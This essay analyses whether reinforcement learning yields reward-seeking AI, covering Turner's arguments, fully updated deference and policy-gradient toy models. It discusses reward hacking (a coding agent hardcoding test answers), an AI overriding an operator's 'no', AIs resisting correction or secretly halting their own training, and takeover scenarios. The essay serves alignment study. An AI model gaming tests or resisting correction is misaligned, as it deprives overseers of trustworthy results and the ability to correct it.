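new V(s) = old V(s) + [r + V(s′) − old V(s)]

A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese comes to value the sound. In the simple case where an agent keeps a separate estimate of each situation's value, the estimates converge on the true values if the reward signal is right on average about the basic value of each step. They don't converge on the true values if the signal is systematically misleading, as when a creature's basic value is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar.

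He concludes that a rational agent of this kind won't wirehead, because doing so would produce misleading evidence about its own goal. That is plausible for an agent that models where its signals come from and can discount the ones it manufactured. But the temporal-difference formula is the same whether we call *r* evidence or not. A mouse that learned only by this formula and found a lever that produced the signal would come to value the lever. The protection against wireheading comes from the agent's model of what causes the signal, so a designer who wants that protection has to supply the model or get the agent to learn it.

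### Whether the assumed link can be right

Every design that infers a goal needs an assumption about how the evidence depends on the goal. The agent never observes the goal, so it can't check the assumption against it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer therefore has to specify the assumption. A common choice is to assume that people take better actions more often than worse ones, but this assumption doesn't describe a person whom the agent has deceived or threatened.

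Armstrong and Mindermann proved how much depends on this choice in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose the operator always puts her own cans in the bin. She may want a tidy office and be good at getting one. She may want a filthy office and always choose the worst way to get one. Or she may want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same actions, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

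Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of what a person wants probably won't select the sensible one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the person. The account on which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always fails to get it, is hardly longer than the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. The account on which she wants nothing can be about as short as any. The sensible account is probably longer than that, because it has to record her biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods in one experiment, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

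They write that their result gives "no reason for despair". People regularly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. If designers could find a small set of these *normative assumptions* and build them in, the rest might be learned from data. The theorem shows that someone has to add assumptions, but not how hard that would be. Even the modest assumption that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want excludes one of the three operators.

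Some wrong assumptions are harder to exclude. Cohen's magic box allowed two models of where reward comes from, and an agent that treats reward as evidence of what people want faces a similar choice. If its only evidence is the count of cans in the bin, that evidence fits equally well whether the operator wants cans in the bin or a high count. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows more broadly that when the reward depends on a hidden state, the learning problem is in general unsolvable, even if the agent can't make irreversible mistakes.

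### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a reason to let people correct it. For example, the trash robot might find a box of papers on the floor. Binning the box is worth 10 if it is trash and −12 if someone needs it, and the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance it is trash. Binning it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, and leaving it is worth 0. If the robot first asks an operator who knows the answer, it bins the box only if it is trash, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

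After years of watching the office, the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that such a box is trash. Suppose also that the operator always says no when someone needs the box, but mistakenly says no to 1 in 50 pieces of trash. Binning the box without asking is now worth 9.98, and obeying her answer is worth 9.79. If she says no, the robot will calculate a 95 per cent chance that she is mistaken and bin the box anyway.

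Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises this as an obstacle to using moral uncertainty to make AIs accept shutdown. If people know something about an AI's goal that it doesn't, that may not be enough reason for it to let them switch it off. It may do better to learn what they know by observing them and then pursue the goal without them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's response to CHAI, the centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper on the cooperative robot.

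Defenders of the approach can reply that if the robot's 99.9 per cent confidence is well founded, it is right to ignore the operator, because doing so prevents a lot of trash from being kept by mistake. New situations should also keep an agent uncertain for a long time. But people want to be able to correct an AI mainly in case its confidence is misplaced. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could correct its beliefs about the colour, but it would dismiss their objections to the paperclips as mistakes. The deference problem is therefore most serious when the assumed link, or the range of goals the AI considers, is wrong.

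An agent that only wants to act well may also stop asking questions well before it has learned everything about its goal, because the remaining answers wouldn't change its plans. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two ways to choose which expert demonstration to request. The first is to choose the demonstration expected to reveal the most about the expert's reward function. The second is to choose the one expected to reveal the most about how to act well. Under the second method, once the agent knows to avoid a place, it doesn't request demonstrations just to learn exactly how bad that place is.

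Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to keep correction possible. Their agent would learn what the user wants but, like the agent that ignores future changes to its rule, it would ignore any future change to its learning process. It would then have no motive to stop the user from replacing that process with a fixed rule if the learning began to go wrong. The user would still have to notice the problem in time, and the agent would have no particular motive to help her notice.

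### What language-model training does with a high score

Developers don't explicitly build today's language models to treat reward as evidence about a goal. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the standard method, the optimization relies only on reward models. People's choices do serve as evidence when developers fit the reward model, but the usual result is a single estimate, which becomes the target for later training. In the plain policy gradient rule, a reward of 40 changes the weights eight times as much as a reward of 5 for the same action, so the trash robot with the poster would have learned to knock the camera.

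Developers can supply some of the missing doubt themselves. The Avalon-M1 team treated high scores as a reason to look more closely, and reconstructed the highest-scoring sessions in each environment. But the model's own scepticism still depends on its training. The formula is compatible with a coding agent that reads its own test results and learns to distrust a pass that came too easily, but also with one that learns to accept any pass.

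Turner would not consider the omission a flaw, because a tool for shaping a network can work even if the network has no beliefs about the tool.

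## The reply that reward shapes thinking and is not a goal

Turner's example of such a tool is a dog treat. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, so for most of the training the treats are an inaccurate record of how well the dog is doing what she wants. They still work, because they make the dog lift its paws more often, and standing is easier to learn from there.

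The example comes from Turner's essay against dividing alignment into outer and inner parts. His position contains three claims:

1. Reward is not a trained system's goal by definition. Whether a given system pursues its reward is a fact that somebody has to find out.
2. Reward functions don't represent goals. They produce numbers that change a network, and those numbers needn't express how good an outcome is.
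3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not, in practice, mainly pursue their reward.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, a reader could agree that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward a system's goal and still predict that most capable systems will end up pursuing it.

### Where reward enters the update

A few lines of algebra are enough to derive the policy gradient rule. Suppose the trash robot has to choose one action *a*. Its policy takes that action with probability π(a), and the action earns the reward R(a). The expected reward is

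J = Σ π(a) R(a)

where the sum covers every possible action. Training changes the weights to make J larger, so it needs the gradient of J. The weights determine π(a), but they have no effect on what a given action earns, so R(a) behaves like a constant:

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The robot can't try every action before each update, so engineers want an expression they can estimate from the actions it happens to take. The gradient of log π(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a), which lets them replace ∇π(a) with π(a) ∇ log π(a):

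∇J = Σ π(a) × R(a) ∇ log π(a)

The right-hand side is the average of R(a) ∇ log π(a) over the robot's own choices. A single choice gives an estimate of that average, and multiplying the estimate by the step size α gives the rule for changing the weights.

The same steps work for an episode with many actions. The probability of the episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the world's, such as the chance that a can bounces out of the bin. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's weights. The algorithm therefore needs only the actions and the reward, not a description of the office, the operator or the button.

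For example, suppose the robot is equally likely to carry a can to the bin or drop it. The network gives each option a score called a *logit*, and an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the robot carries the can, log π rises with that option's logit at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the logit for carrying goes up by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the logit for dropping goes down by the same amount. The chance of carrying the next can rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

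Engineers usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward first, which is a prediction of what the reward will be. This makes the estimates less noisy. It doesn't change their average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇ log π(a) is zero. But it does change what a particular reward does to the robot that has just carried a can:

| Recorded reward | Baseline | Change in the logit for carrying | New chance of carrying |
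| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | none | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | none | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.05 | 47.5% |

In the second row, the computer has recorded the highest possible reward, but the robot has learned nothing because the training program fully predicted the reward.

Reward enters this process only as a multiplier. The network and the action determine the direction of each change, and the reward, minus any baseline, determines how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. Turner's essay against the split adds that engineers could overwrite the reward function after each update and restore it before the next without changing the trained network. Two reward functions that give the same numbers on every training run will produce the same network, even if one would award a billion points for seizing the operator's computer. Those points have no effect on the robot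 if it never seizes the computer in training and nobody shows it the code.

### How far the algebra supports each claim

The derivation is good evidence that reward isn't, by definition, a system's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* opens by quoting a standard textbook's description of reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner held this view throughout his doctorate on the subject. The training algorithm does adjust the network's weights to increase expected reward, J, as the first line of the derivation shows, but the resulting network may not compute anything about J.

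It is easy to confuse claims about the training process with claims about the policy it finds. In a comment on the essay, Turner describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a slide that Turner thought contained the textbook's mistake. Another commenter suggested that Bengio had meant the training process, which does search for a policy with high reward, while Turner had meant the policy itself. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had also meant the policy, but said that Bengio later seemed to back down and that he was unsure of Bengio's overall position.

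Some theorems guarantee a policy that maximizes reward. For example, an algorithm called value iteration keeps a table of how valuable every situation is, and repeatedly updates each value using the values of the situations that can follow. Suppose a reward of 100 is ten steps away, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. The distant reward is now worth about 35, while staying put for 1 point per step is worth 10 in total, so the resulting policy goes after the distant reward. Turner's example is cocaine on the other side of the world. A learning algorithm with this guarantee would make a person go and get it, but real people mostly don't. The guarantee holds only if the table covers every situation, or if a learner tries every action often enough, and an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself.

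Someone can accept the claim about definitions and still expect AIs to seek reward. Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a LessWrong review, withdrew the review because others disagreed with Turner, and then restored it. He still thought it true and worth saying that reward-maximization isn't a tautology, but he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a similarly narrow claim, that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize reward. But it points out that researchers in the field are trying to build systems that maximize a reward function. If they found a reliable way to do so, the derivation above would still be correct but would no longer be relevant.

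The claim that reward functions don't represent goals is partly about how people describe them. In Van Roy's version of the Midas story, the king's wish specifies his preferences, and the genie optimizes that specification. Turner thinks this picture confuses two kinds of thing. He asks what it would mean for a loss function to be aligned with the goal of writing good novels. It might mean that an AI can physically get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that this holds in some mathematical idealization of the learning problem, or that a model a company trains on this loss will write good novels when asked. A publisher cares only about the last of these, and a loss function could have that property without either of the others, just as giving a dog treats for lifting its paws can teach it to stand.

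*Two notions of a goal* (2025) defines two terms that both sides could use. An agent's *target states* are the states its policy leads it to pursue, and its *success metric* is the output of the reward function. An agent typically comes to pursue its target states because training optimized it for the metric. In these terms, Turner's point is that designers should judge a metric by the target states it produces.

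There is also a mathematical reason not to treat most reward functions as specifications. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward *unhackable* if increasing its expected return can never reduce the expected return of the true reward. They expected that leaving some terms out of the true reward might produce such a substitute, but showed that it usually doesn't. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the substitute counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the substitute reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

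Another version of the paper, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, concludes that learned reward functions are perhaps best viewed as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimize. This is close to Turner's view, though it comes from a proof about how bad optimization can be. The paper adds that its strict definitions weaken this conclusion, because a substitute might be safe most of the time or under limited optimization.

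The algebra gives much less support to the prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward. Turner argues that the trash robot is thinking about cans and bins while it learns, so those thoughts lead to reward and grow stronger. If it later discovers that pressing the button would strengthen its habits, that gives it no reason to press, since it has never wanted its habits strengthened. But ∇ log π(a) doesn't single out thoughts about cans. The same update can strengthen thoughts about the grader if a network acts partly on them, and Turner now takes this possibility more seriously for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

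### Why reward need not be ground truth

Turner concedes that an AI that mainly valued its own reward would not value humans, and he includes AIXI in this concession. He writes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that AIXI will always kill its makers and then wirehead forever, unless they give it something like a constant reward. But he denies that designers can learn much from the fate of such an agent about systems they could actually train.

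He goes further and says that designers shouldn't want reward to be ground truth. If the trainer gave the dog a treat only when it stood on command, the treats would be a perfectly accurate measure of success, but an untrained dog might never stand on command and so would learn nothing from them.

Turner also gives an example of a penalty that is correct by the rules but does harm. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its trainers test whether it would leave the lab without permission. Their test scenario leads it to believe that somebody outside is dying and that asking permission would take too long, so it leaves. They penalize it, as their rule requires, and the update makes the AI less likely to help people in danger. He calls this concern mostly theoretical, but the example shows that an accurate penalty can still teach an AI something harmful.

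Turner's most provocative example is a plan to reward an AI whenever it makes a person smile. Smiles would be a terrible goal for a powerful AI, which could maximize them by forcing people's faces into smiles or tampering with the camera. Turner replies that the plan is certain to fail only if no likely sequence of these rewards would lead the AI to develop any real concern for people, and he doesn't think anyone has shown that. He doesn't recommend the plan, and he accepts that it could fail even if nobody knows how. He objects that researchers design elaborate grading schemes before they can predict what this simple one would do.

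### One hard problem or two

Turner argues that writing a safe objective and then making an AI care about nothing else turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones, either of which may be harder than alignment.

Suppose a company wants diamonds, and builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An AI that cares about the grade has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, so the company must build a grader that a superintelligence can't fool. If the AI cares about diamonds instead, it has no reason to look for such plans, because they would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner compares the company's approach to creating a superintelligent sociopath who wants only to make toasters, and then arranging the world so that the only way to get toasters is to make diamonds. He is 95 per cent confident that any grader like the company's would give some inputs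 high scores for reasons unrelated to what it was meant to grade.

He also argues in the essay that no physical reward could be safe to maximize. Any procedure that outputs a number has to run on some machine. If the number is high when the AI does what people want, the AI could make it higher by altering the machine. A penalty for tampering doesn't help if the AI looks far enough ahead. If honest work earns 0.9 per step, tampering earns 1, and the one-off penalty is 50, tampering earns more in total after 500 steps. Capping the reward removes the gain from tampering once honest work reliably earns the maximum, but the AI might still tamper to make sure it gets the maximum. This argument is at least as strong as anything Yudkowsky says about rewards in item 18. Turner concludes that nobody should try to build an AI that maximizes a reward.

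Turner uses people as evidence against the inner half of the strategy. The brain has its own reward circuitry, and he argues that human values are not aligned with it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't acting to get more reward, or to bring about the conditions that usually trigger it. People who do optimize their reward circuitry are not an attractive model. Turner cites a 1986 case report about a woman whose doctors implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic pleasure, and over two years she neglected her family and hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

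On this view, a failure of inner alignment is the only process that has ever produced human values, so a programme that tries to eliminate such failures rules out the one method known to work. The argument is an analogy between brains and artificial networks, and Turner guesses that it is worth only about one bit of evidence, enough to halve the odds in favour of the outer and inner approach. Someone who began at even odds would end at a probability of one in three.

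In defence of the split, Christiano commented on a draft that reward only has to correlate with human values in the situations the agent can reach, well enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. This is a weaker requirement than capturing human values exactly, but it is still demanding for an agent much more intelligent than its graders. Another defence is that engineers know how to write a reward function but not how to write a value into a network. Turner admits this, but replies that a network that cares only about its objective would also need a particular internal structure, and that he has seen no detailed account of what that structure would be or how training would produce it.

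He also grants that the split is harmless in some cases. In chess the whole board is visible and a program can check who won, so engineers can reward wins and rely on training to produce good play. In an analogy from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, the view that training produces systems with high reward is like Newtonian mechanics, and the view that reward shapes a network update by update is like quantum mechanics. The Newtonian view is easier to use and often good enough, as long as its users remember where it fails.

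Evan Hubinger, who helped to introduce the terms, has conceded part of the criticism. Turner quotes him as saying that their biggest mistake in formulating the terms was to presume that there was one right way to build an aligned model, by finding an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. He concedes a mistake about strategy, but the terms may or may not still be useful for describing what can go wrong. For example, a company whose robot bins red scarves still needs to know whether to change the reward or the training runs.

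### What Yudkowsky was claiming

Turner has described Yudkowsky's list as an example of people forecasting doom because they assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximizers by definition. If that were so, the claim about definitions would be enough to refute item 18. But the list doesn't support this description, because item 16 denies that training generally produces reward-maximizers. Item 17, in the version that MIRI publishes, adds that nobody has a general idea of how to get particular inner properties into a system or verify that they are there, which is inconsistent with believing that training reliably produces a desire for reward.

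Together with item 18, these items form a dilemma for anyone who plans to align an AI by giving it the right objective. If training doesn't make the AI pursue the objective, the plan fails for the reason in item 16. If training does, the plan still fails, because the objective is a signal that the AI can get without doing what people want (item 18).

Turner's reading has better support elsewhere. In item 19, Yudkowsky writes that the current paradigm, to the extent it works at all, works on paper only for aligning systems with direct functions of their sense data and rewards. This does treat a system that pursues reward or sensory input as the result of successful training. Turner answers that nobody knows how to make a network care about its sense data either, and that on paper, reward aligns an agent with whatever its strengthened computations are about, which may be trash. He also quotes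 Yudkowsky's remark that alignment would be easier, though not easy, if a loss function exactly captured what people want. Turner takes this to show that Yudkowsky still judges a loss function by how well it represents a goal.

Turner and Yudkowsky disagree less about what training produces than Turner suggests, since both expect a trained system to care about something other than its reward. They disagree about whether a reward function ought to represent what people want, and about what to expect when a system acquires a different goal. In item 16, Yudkowsky gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced people who use contraception. He calls it the only case we know about. Turner objects that every human childhood is another case, and a closer one, because a brain learns from its own reward signals by many small adjustments, much as a network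 does. Both think that humans ended up with goals their training didn't specify, but Yudkowsky concludes that designers can't choose what a system will want, while Turner concludes that a system can come to want decent things under a reward that nobody should maximize.

The dilemma leaves this possibility open, since its only conclusion about an AI that fails to learn the objective is that the plan has failed. If a robot trained on button presses came to want a tidy office, inner alignment would have failed, but the company would still have a robot that suited it. Yudkowsky gives his reason for dismissing such luck in item 21. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which training corrects, but an AI with the wrong goal can do perfectly well on every training case. Endlessly many goals would pass training this way, and he sees nothing that would steer it towards the ones people would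 like.

### When wrong rewards shape the wrong habits

Even if reward is a tool for shaping a network and not a goal, it can shape the network badly. Suppose a coding agent writes the expected test answers into its program on 1 per cent of its attempts. The tests accept this every time, so cheating earns 1.0, while honest work earns 0.3 on average because the problems are hard. Cheating therefore earns a higher average reward without solving the problems.

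The calculation is easiest in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of cheating and the chance of honest work. This is about −4.6 when the chance of cheating is 1 per cent, and 0 when it is 50 per cent. In versions of the policy gradient that correct for how rarely the agent tries each action, each update raises the log-odds by the step size times the gap in reward, which is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Cheating then makes up half of the agent's behaviour after 4.6 / 0.07, or about 66 updates, and 99 per cent after about 131. Without the correction, learning is slower at first because the agent rarely cheats and so is rarely rewarded for it. If each update averages over many attempts, and the network has one adjustable logit for each option, the uncorrected rule takes about 770 updates to bring cheating to half.

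The agent never needs to want reward or know that rewards exist. Turner's first and third claims could both be true of it, and it would still cheat, because its developers' signal didn't match what they wanted. The formula he relies on predicts this. A false reward matters more because reward shapes behaviour so effectively.

Turner accepts that the quality of rewards matters. He distinguishes the modest claim that it is better, all else equal, to reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour from the ambitious claim that designers need a reward that can't reasonably be gamed, even far outside normal human experience. He thinks people defend the ambitious claim by retreating to the modest one. The example of the coding agent is evidence only for the modest claim.

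A reward that is safe to maximize has to be right in every situation a superintelligence could bring about, while a reward that shapes a network only has to be good enough in the runs that training samples. The worst cases in item 18, where an AI replaces its operators or takes over the machine that issues reward, may never occur in those runs, and a mistake in the reward that is never sampled doesn't affect any update. Turner expects feedback to matter most in early and middle training, when the system is still too weak to fool people in ways they couldn't discover. By the time a system is superintelligent, he argues, it could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, and the accuracy of its reward would make no difference. This is his best case that the demand for ground truth was a mistake, because it replaces a standard that nobody knows how to meet with one that developers can work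 towards by checking samples and fixing tests.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the problem he described remains. The errors in item 20 are systematic errors in human judgment, so they turn up in ordinary training runs from the start. Developers can fix the errors they notice, but when they miss one, they strengthen whatever produced it and can't tell from the reward that they have. Even when the reward is correct, they can't be sure what they have strengthened. *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A robot that tidies because it wants a tidy floor gets the same behaviorist reward as one that tidies because somebody is watching, as long as their actions and the results are the same.

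Turner discussed a case of this kind with Hubinger and wrote it up as a dialogue in the essay's appendix. Hubinger called the dialogue a reasonable picture of his view. In the case, a person watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. A convincing display over the glass could fool her into rewarding it for touching a silver coin. Turner says this doesn't matter if the AI comes to care about gold coins, since it would then have no wish to fool her. Hubinger agrees that it technically doesn't matter in that case, but he expects that in reality she would need to give more rewards to rule out silver coins, and possibly some to discourage deception during training. To give those rewards correctly, she would have to know what is behind the display.

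For a system that doesn't pursue its reward, Turner has therefore removed the need for a signal that stays accurate under unlimited optimization, so item 18's conclusion doesn't apply to it. But people still need to know, during training, whether the rewarded behaviour was what they wanted. This is a smaller problem than the original ground-truth problem because it covers fewer situations and tolerates some errors. It may still be lethal if the remaining errors give a system the wrong values before anyone can detect them.

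Turner argues that early success would last. An AI that came to care about bananas early in training, and understood how training worked, would try to steer its later training so that it kept caring about bananas, because otherwise there would be fewer of them. He calls this a reasonably strong case but not an airtight one. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has learned to care about passing tests by any available means. Turner writes in a note to the essay that an AI whose unaligned values had hardened could probably avoid the updates that would correct them. Both outcomes depend on which values a given series of rewards produces first, and Turner calls our inability to predict and control this the bottleneck in alignment.

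## Whether training favours agents that pursue reward

A common argument holds that enough training should produce a system that wants reward. The reasoning is that training keeps the changes to a network that raise its reward, and that a capable system that wants reward and understands how its grader assigns it should earn at least as much as a system that wants anything else.

This is a prediction about what a search process will find, so the algebra of the policy gradient doesn't settle it. Turner answered the argument in his 2022 essay, and other researchers discussed it further in the comments.

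### Selection for whatever comes with reward

Turner's main answer is that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, as redness did in the maze with red doors. Højmark and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray and ignored the signs of the disease.

A policy with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the trash robot decides whether to pick something up by adding two numbers. The weight *u* counts if the robot sees trash, and the weight *v* counts if it expects a reward. Its chance of acting is

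p = 1 / (1 + e^−(uT + vE))

where T is 1 if the robot sees trash and 0 if it doesn't, and E is 1 if it expects a reward and 0 if it doesn't.

In every training episode there is trash on the floor and the robot expects a reward for binning it, so T and E are both 1. When the robot acts and earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient rule raises *u* by α(1 − p)T and *v* by α(1 − p)E, which are equal. If both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first reward raises each by 0.05. Later updates also change them equally, so the gap between the weights stays the same however long training lasts.

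We can tell the weights apart by giving the robot a choice between binning trash for no reward and getting a reward with no trash involved. It chooses these with probabilities proportional to e^*u* and e^*v*, respectively. The table compares three robots that start with different weights and train until *u* + *v* is 6.

| Robot | *u* and *v* at the start | *u* and *v* after training | Chance of binning trash in training | Chance of choosing trash over reward |
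| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 and 0 | 4 and 2 | 99.8% | 88% |
| B | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 99.8% | 50% |
| C | 0 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 99.8% | 12% |

Only the sum of the weights affects behaviour in training, so the three robots have the same chance of success at every stage. Robot C comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer and robot A doesn't, but that difference comes entirely from their starting weights.

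Both considerations contribute to every decision this robot makes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026; RL stands for reinforcement learning) instead describes a system that acts on one of three motivations at a time. One motivation usually fails at the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only one of them also works in new situations. In three simulated runs with different starting mixtures, performance in training looked identical, but only the run that began with more of the motivation that works in both settings behaved well in new situations.

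In that model, an early lead also grows, because the motivation the system acts on more often receives larger updates. Suppose a system starts out acting on a useless motivation 90 per cent of the time, a wish for a tidy office 6 per cent of the time and a wish for reward 4 per cent of the time. If the last two earn the same reward and the updates are very small, then under the plain policy gradient rule, by the time the useless motivation has fallen to 1 per cent, the system acts on the wish for tidiness about 91.5 per cent of the time and the wish for reward about 7.5 per cent, so a lead of 3 to 2 has grown to about 12 to 1. With larger steps and fewer attempts per update, luck in the first few attempts can decide which motivation gets ahead. Geodesic cautions that none of this proves that language models learn in the same way.

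### Evolution and people

Turner also argues that the selection argument wrongly implies that evolution made people who want genetic fitness above all. Selecting for X doesn't always produce an agent that wants X, so anyone who claims that it does for reward has to give a further reason.

Christiano agreed that people are poor maximizers of fitness, but he thought they do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. Evolution shows that selection doesn't always produce a desire for what it selects for, but it may still tend to. Even a partial desire for reward might be worrying in a powerful AI.

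People also learn from reward within their lifetimes, yet few of them seek direct stimulation of their reward circuitry. Turner's explanation is that they first come to care about friends, dogs and other things. By the time they learn that a drug or an electrode could give them reward directly, they can foresee that using it would make them care less about those things, so they stay away. He expects most AIs to have the same reason to avoid the reward button and, like people, to have only a secondary interest in reward.

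Christiano didn't find the human case very informative, because much more goes on in a human brain than learning from reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replied that advanced reinforcement learning programs also contain many parts that do other things, and people still call them reinforcement learning agents. Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, drew the opposite conclusion to Turner's. He thinks people optimize for reward but do it badly, because they judge a future by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how good those feel. He thinks the thought of abandoning one's family for a pleasure machine is vivid enough to outweigh all the pleasure, and that a better reasoner would pursue reward more strictly. If he is right, people's reluctance to use such a machine is weak evidence of what a more capable AI would do.

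### Rewards that the agent never collects

The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy require a learner to keep trying every action, which no real agent does. In a reply to a commenter, Turner gave an example of how an agent's choices might prevent it from learning to want a larger reward. Suppose training has rewarded an agent with 1 point for each raspberry, so that it now wants raspberries. It enters a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100 points. The agent avoids the blueberry because it predicts that eating it would make the agent seek blueberries instead of raspberries.

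The policy gradient can hardly correct this. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the blueberry, the 100 points add only 0.0001 to its expected reward.

Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre. He thought an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can surely predict the reward too, and he expected an agent that plans with such predictions to take the blueberry. His example was EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. A third participant defended Turner, arguing that such agents usually plan with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good each situation is, which can differ from the reward. Turner's example works only if, when the agent first understands its training, this estimate is still higher for raspberries and has not caught up with the true reward.

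To avoid its reward button, an AI must also be able to foresee what pressing it would do. Turner accepted that an AI that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, so he advised designers to keep the button out of reach until the AI could model the effects of pressing it.

### When reward and the task come apart in training

Christiano's main objection was that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He called this a strong initial reason to expect gradient descent to find a policy that pursues reward. The two policies would do equally well only if doing the task always earned the most reward, which would take extraordinary care to arrange.

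The two-weight robot shows how an imperfect reward breaks the tie. Suppose the operator can be fooled into pressing the button when the robot waves an empty gripper over the bin, and the robot has come to expect this. In such an episode T is 0 and E is 1, so a reward raises *v* and leaves *u* unchanged. Robot A finished its training with *u* at 4 and *v* at 2, and *v* would take about 510 of these episodes, on average, to catch up. Some errors have the opposite effect, though. If the robot bins trash when it expects no reward and then gets one, only *u* rises.

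Geodesic's model supports Christiano's side on this point. In one version, cheating earns 1, while honest work earns 0.8 because some tasks are too hard. A system that seldom cheats at the start first learns to work honestly, but further training gradually moves it to cheating. If updates are exact and very small, and training lasts long enough, the system always ends up with the highest-reward option. A good starting point then only delays this result, although the delay may be longer than any training run a developer would pay for.

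Turner replied that Christiano had explained why training should find such a policy, but not how it would. If a maze agent earns reward for turning right when the exit is on the right, but not when there is a wall there, the updates favour computations that distinguish exits from walls. He saw no similar reason for the agent to track a number in a computer that it wasn't looking at. Christiano had asked why, by this reasoning, the early language model GPT-3 ever learned what words mean and not just the statistical associations between them. Turner answered that pretraining gives language models an exact correction towards the right word, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what the agent did.

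Neither of them denied that training could produce a reward-seeker. Turner's examples are persuasive for an agent that knows only its maze, but less so for a system that can read about its grader, works out what the grader will accept, and often finds that this differs from the instructions.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of Turner's view. He had written earlier that an objective function is powerful because samples from it shape an agent's motivations, and that designers should worry less about its extreme optima, which won't come up in training. But he thought Turner's essay overstated how many people made the mistake it described, and he asked whether Turner disagreed with anything specific in Cotra's account of how AI takeover might happen. Turner said he had considered going through her essay for disagreements but chose to present a new way of thinking instead.

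Ngo's question is a good test because Cotra's scenario relies on many corrections by fallible graders, not on a definition, and those corrections are the cases where reward and the task differ. Ngo added that improving the reward function step by step is one of very few tools developers have for shaping how a system thinks. Turner replied that he had little idea how to improve a reward function for that purpose.

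### Agents that learn to follow the reward

Turner limited his essay to *model-free* policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building an explicit model of the world to plan with. His main argument doesn't cover AIXI or programs that search for their highest-scoring option each time they act, as chess engines do.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that the claim can fail even with this restriction, because a model-free method can train a network that does its own planning. In his example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a left arm and a right arm, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right arm, the network still chooses left, as Turner would predict.

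The second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input. It trains with the same method while the arms sometimes swap rewards. After a swap, it chooses the wrong arm a few times and then switches to the right one, even though its weights don't change. It has learned to infer from its past rewards which arm now gives reward.

An invented example shows why it might wait for, say, five failures before switching arms. Suppose the better arm fails 20 per cent of the time and the worse arm 80 per cent. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. If the odds of a recent swap were 1 to 1,000, five failures would raise them to 1,024 to 1,000, making the other arm the slightly better choice.

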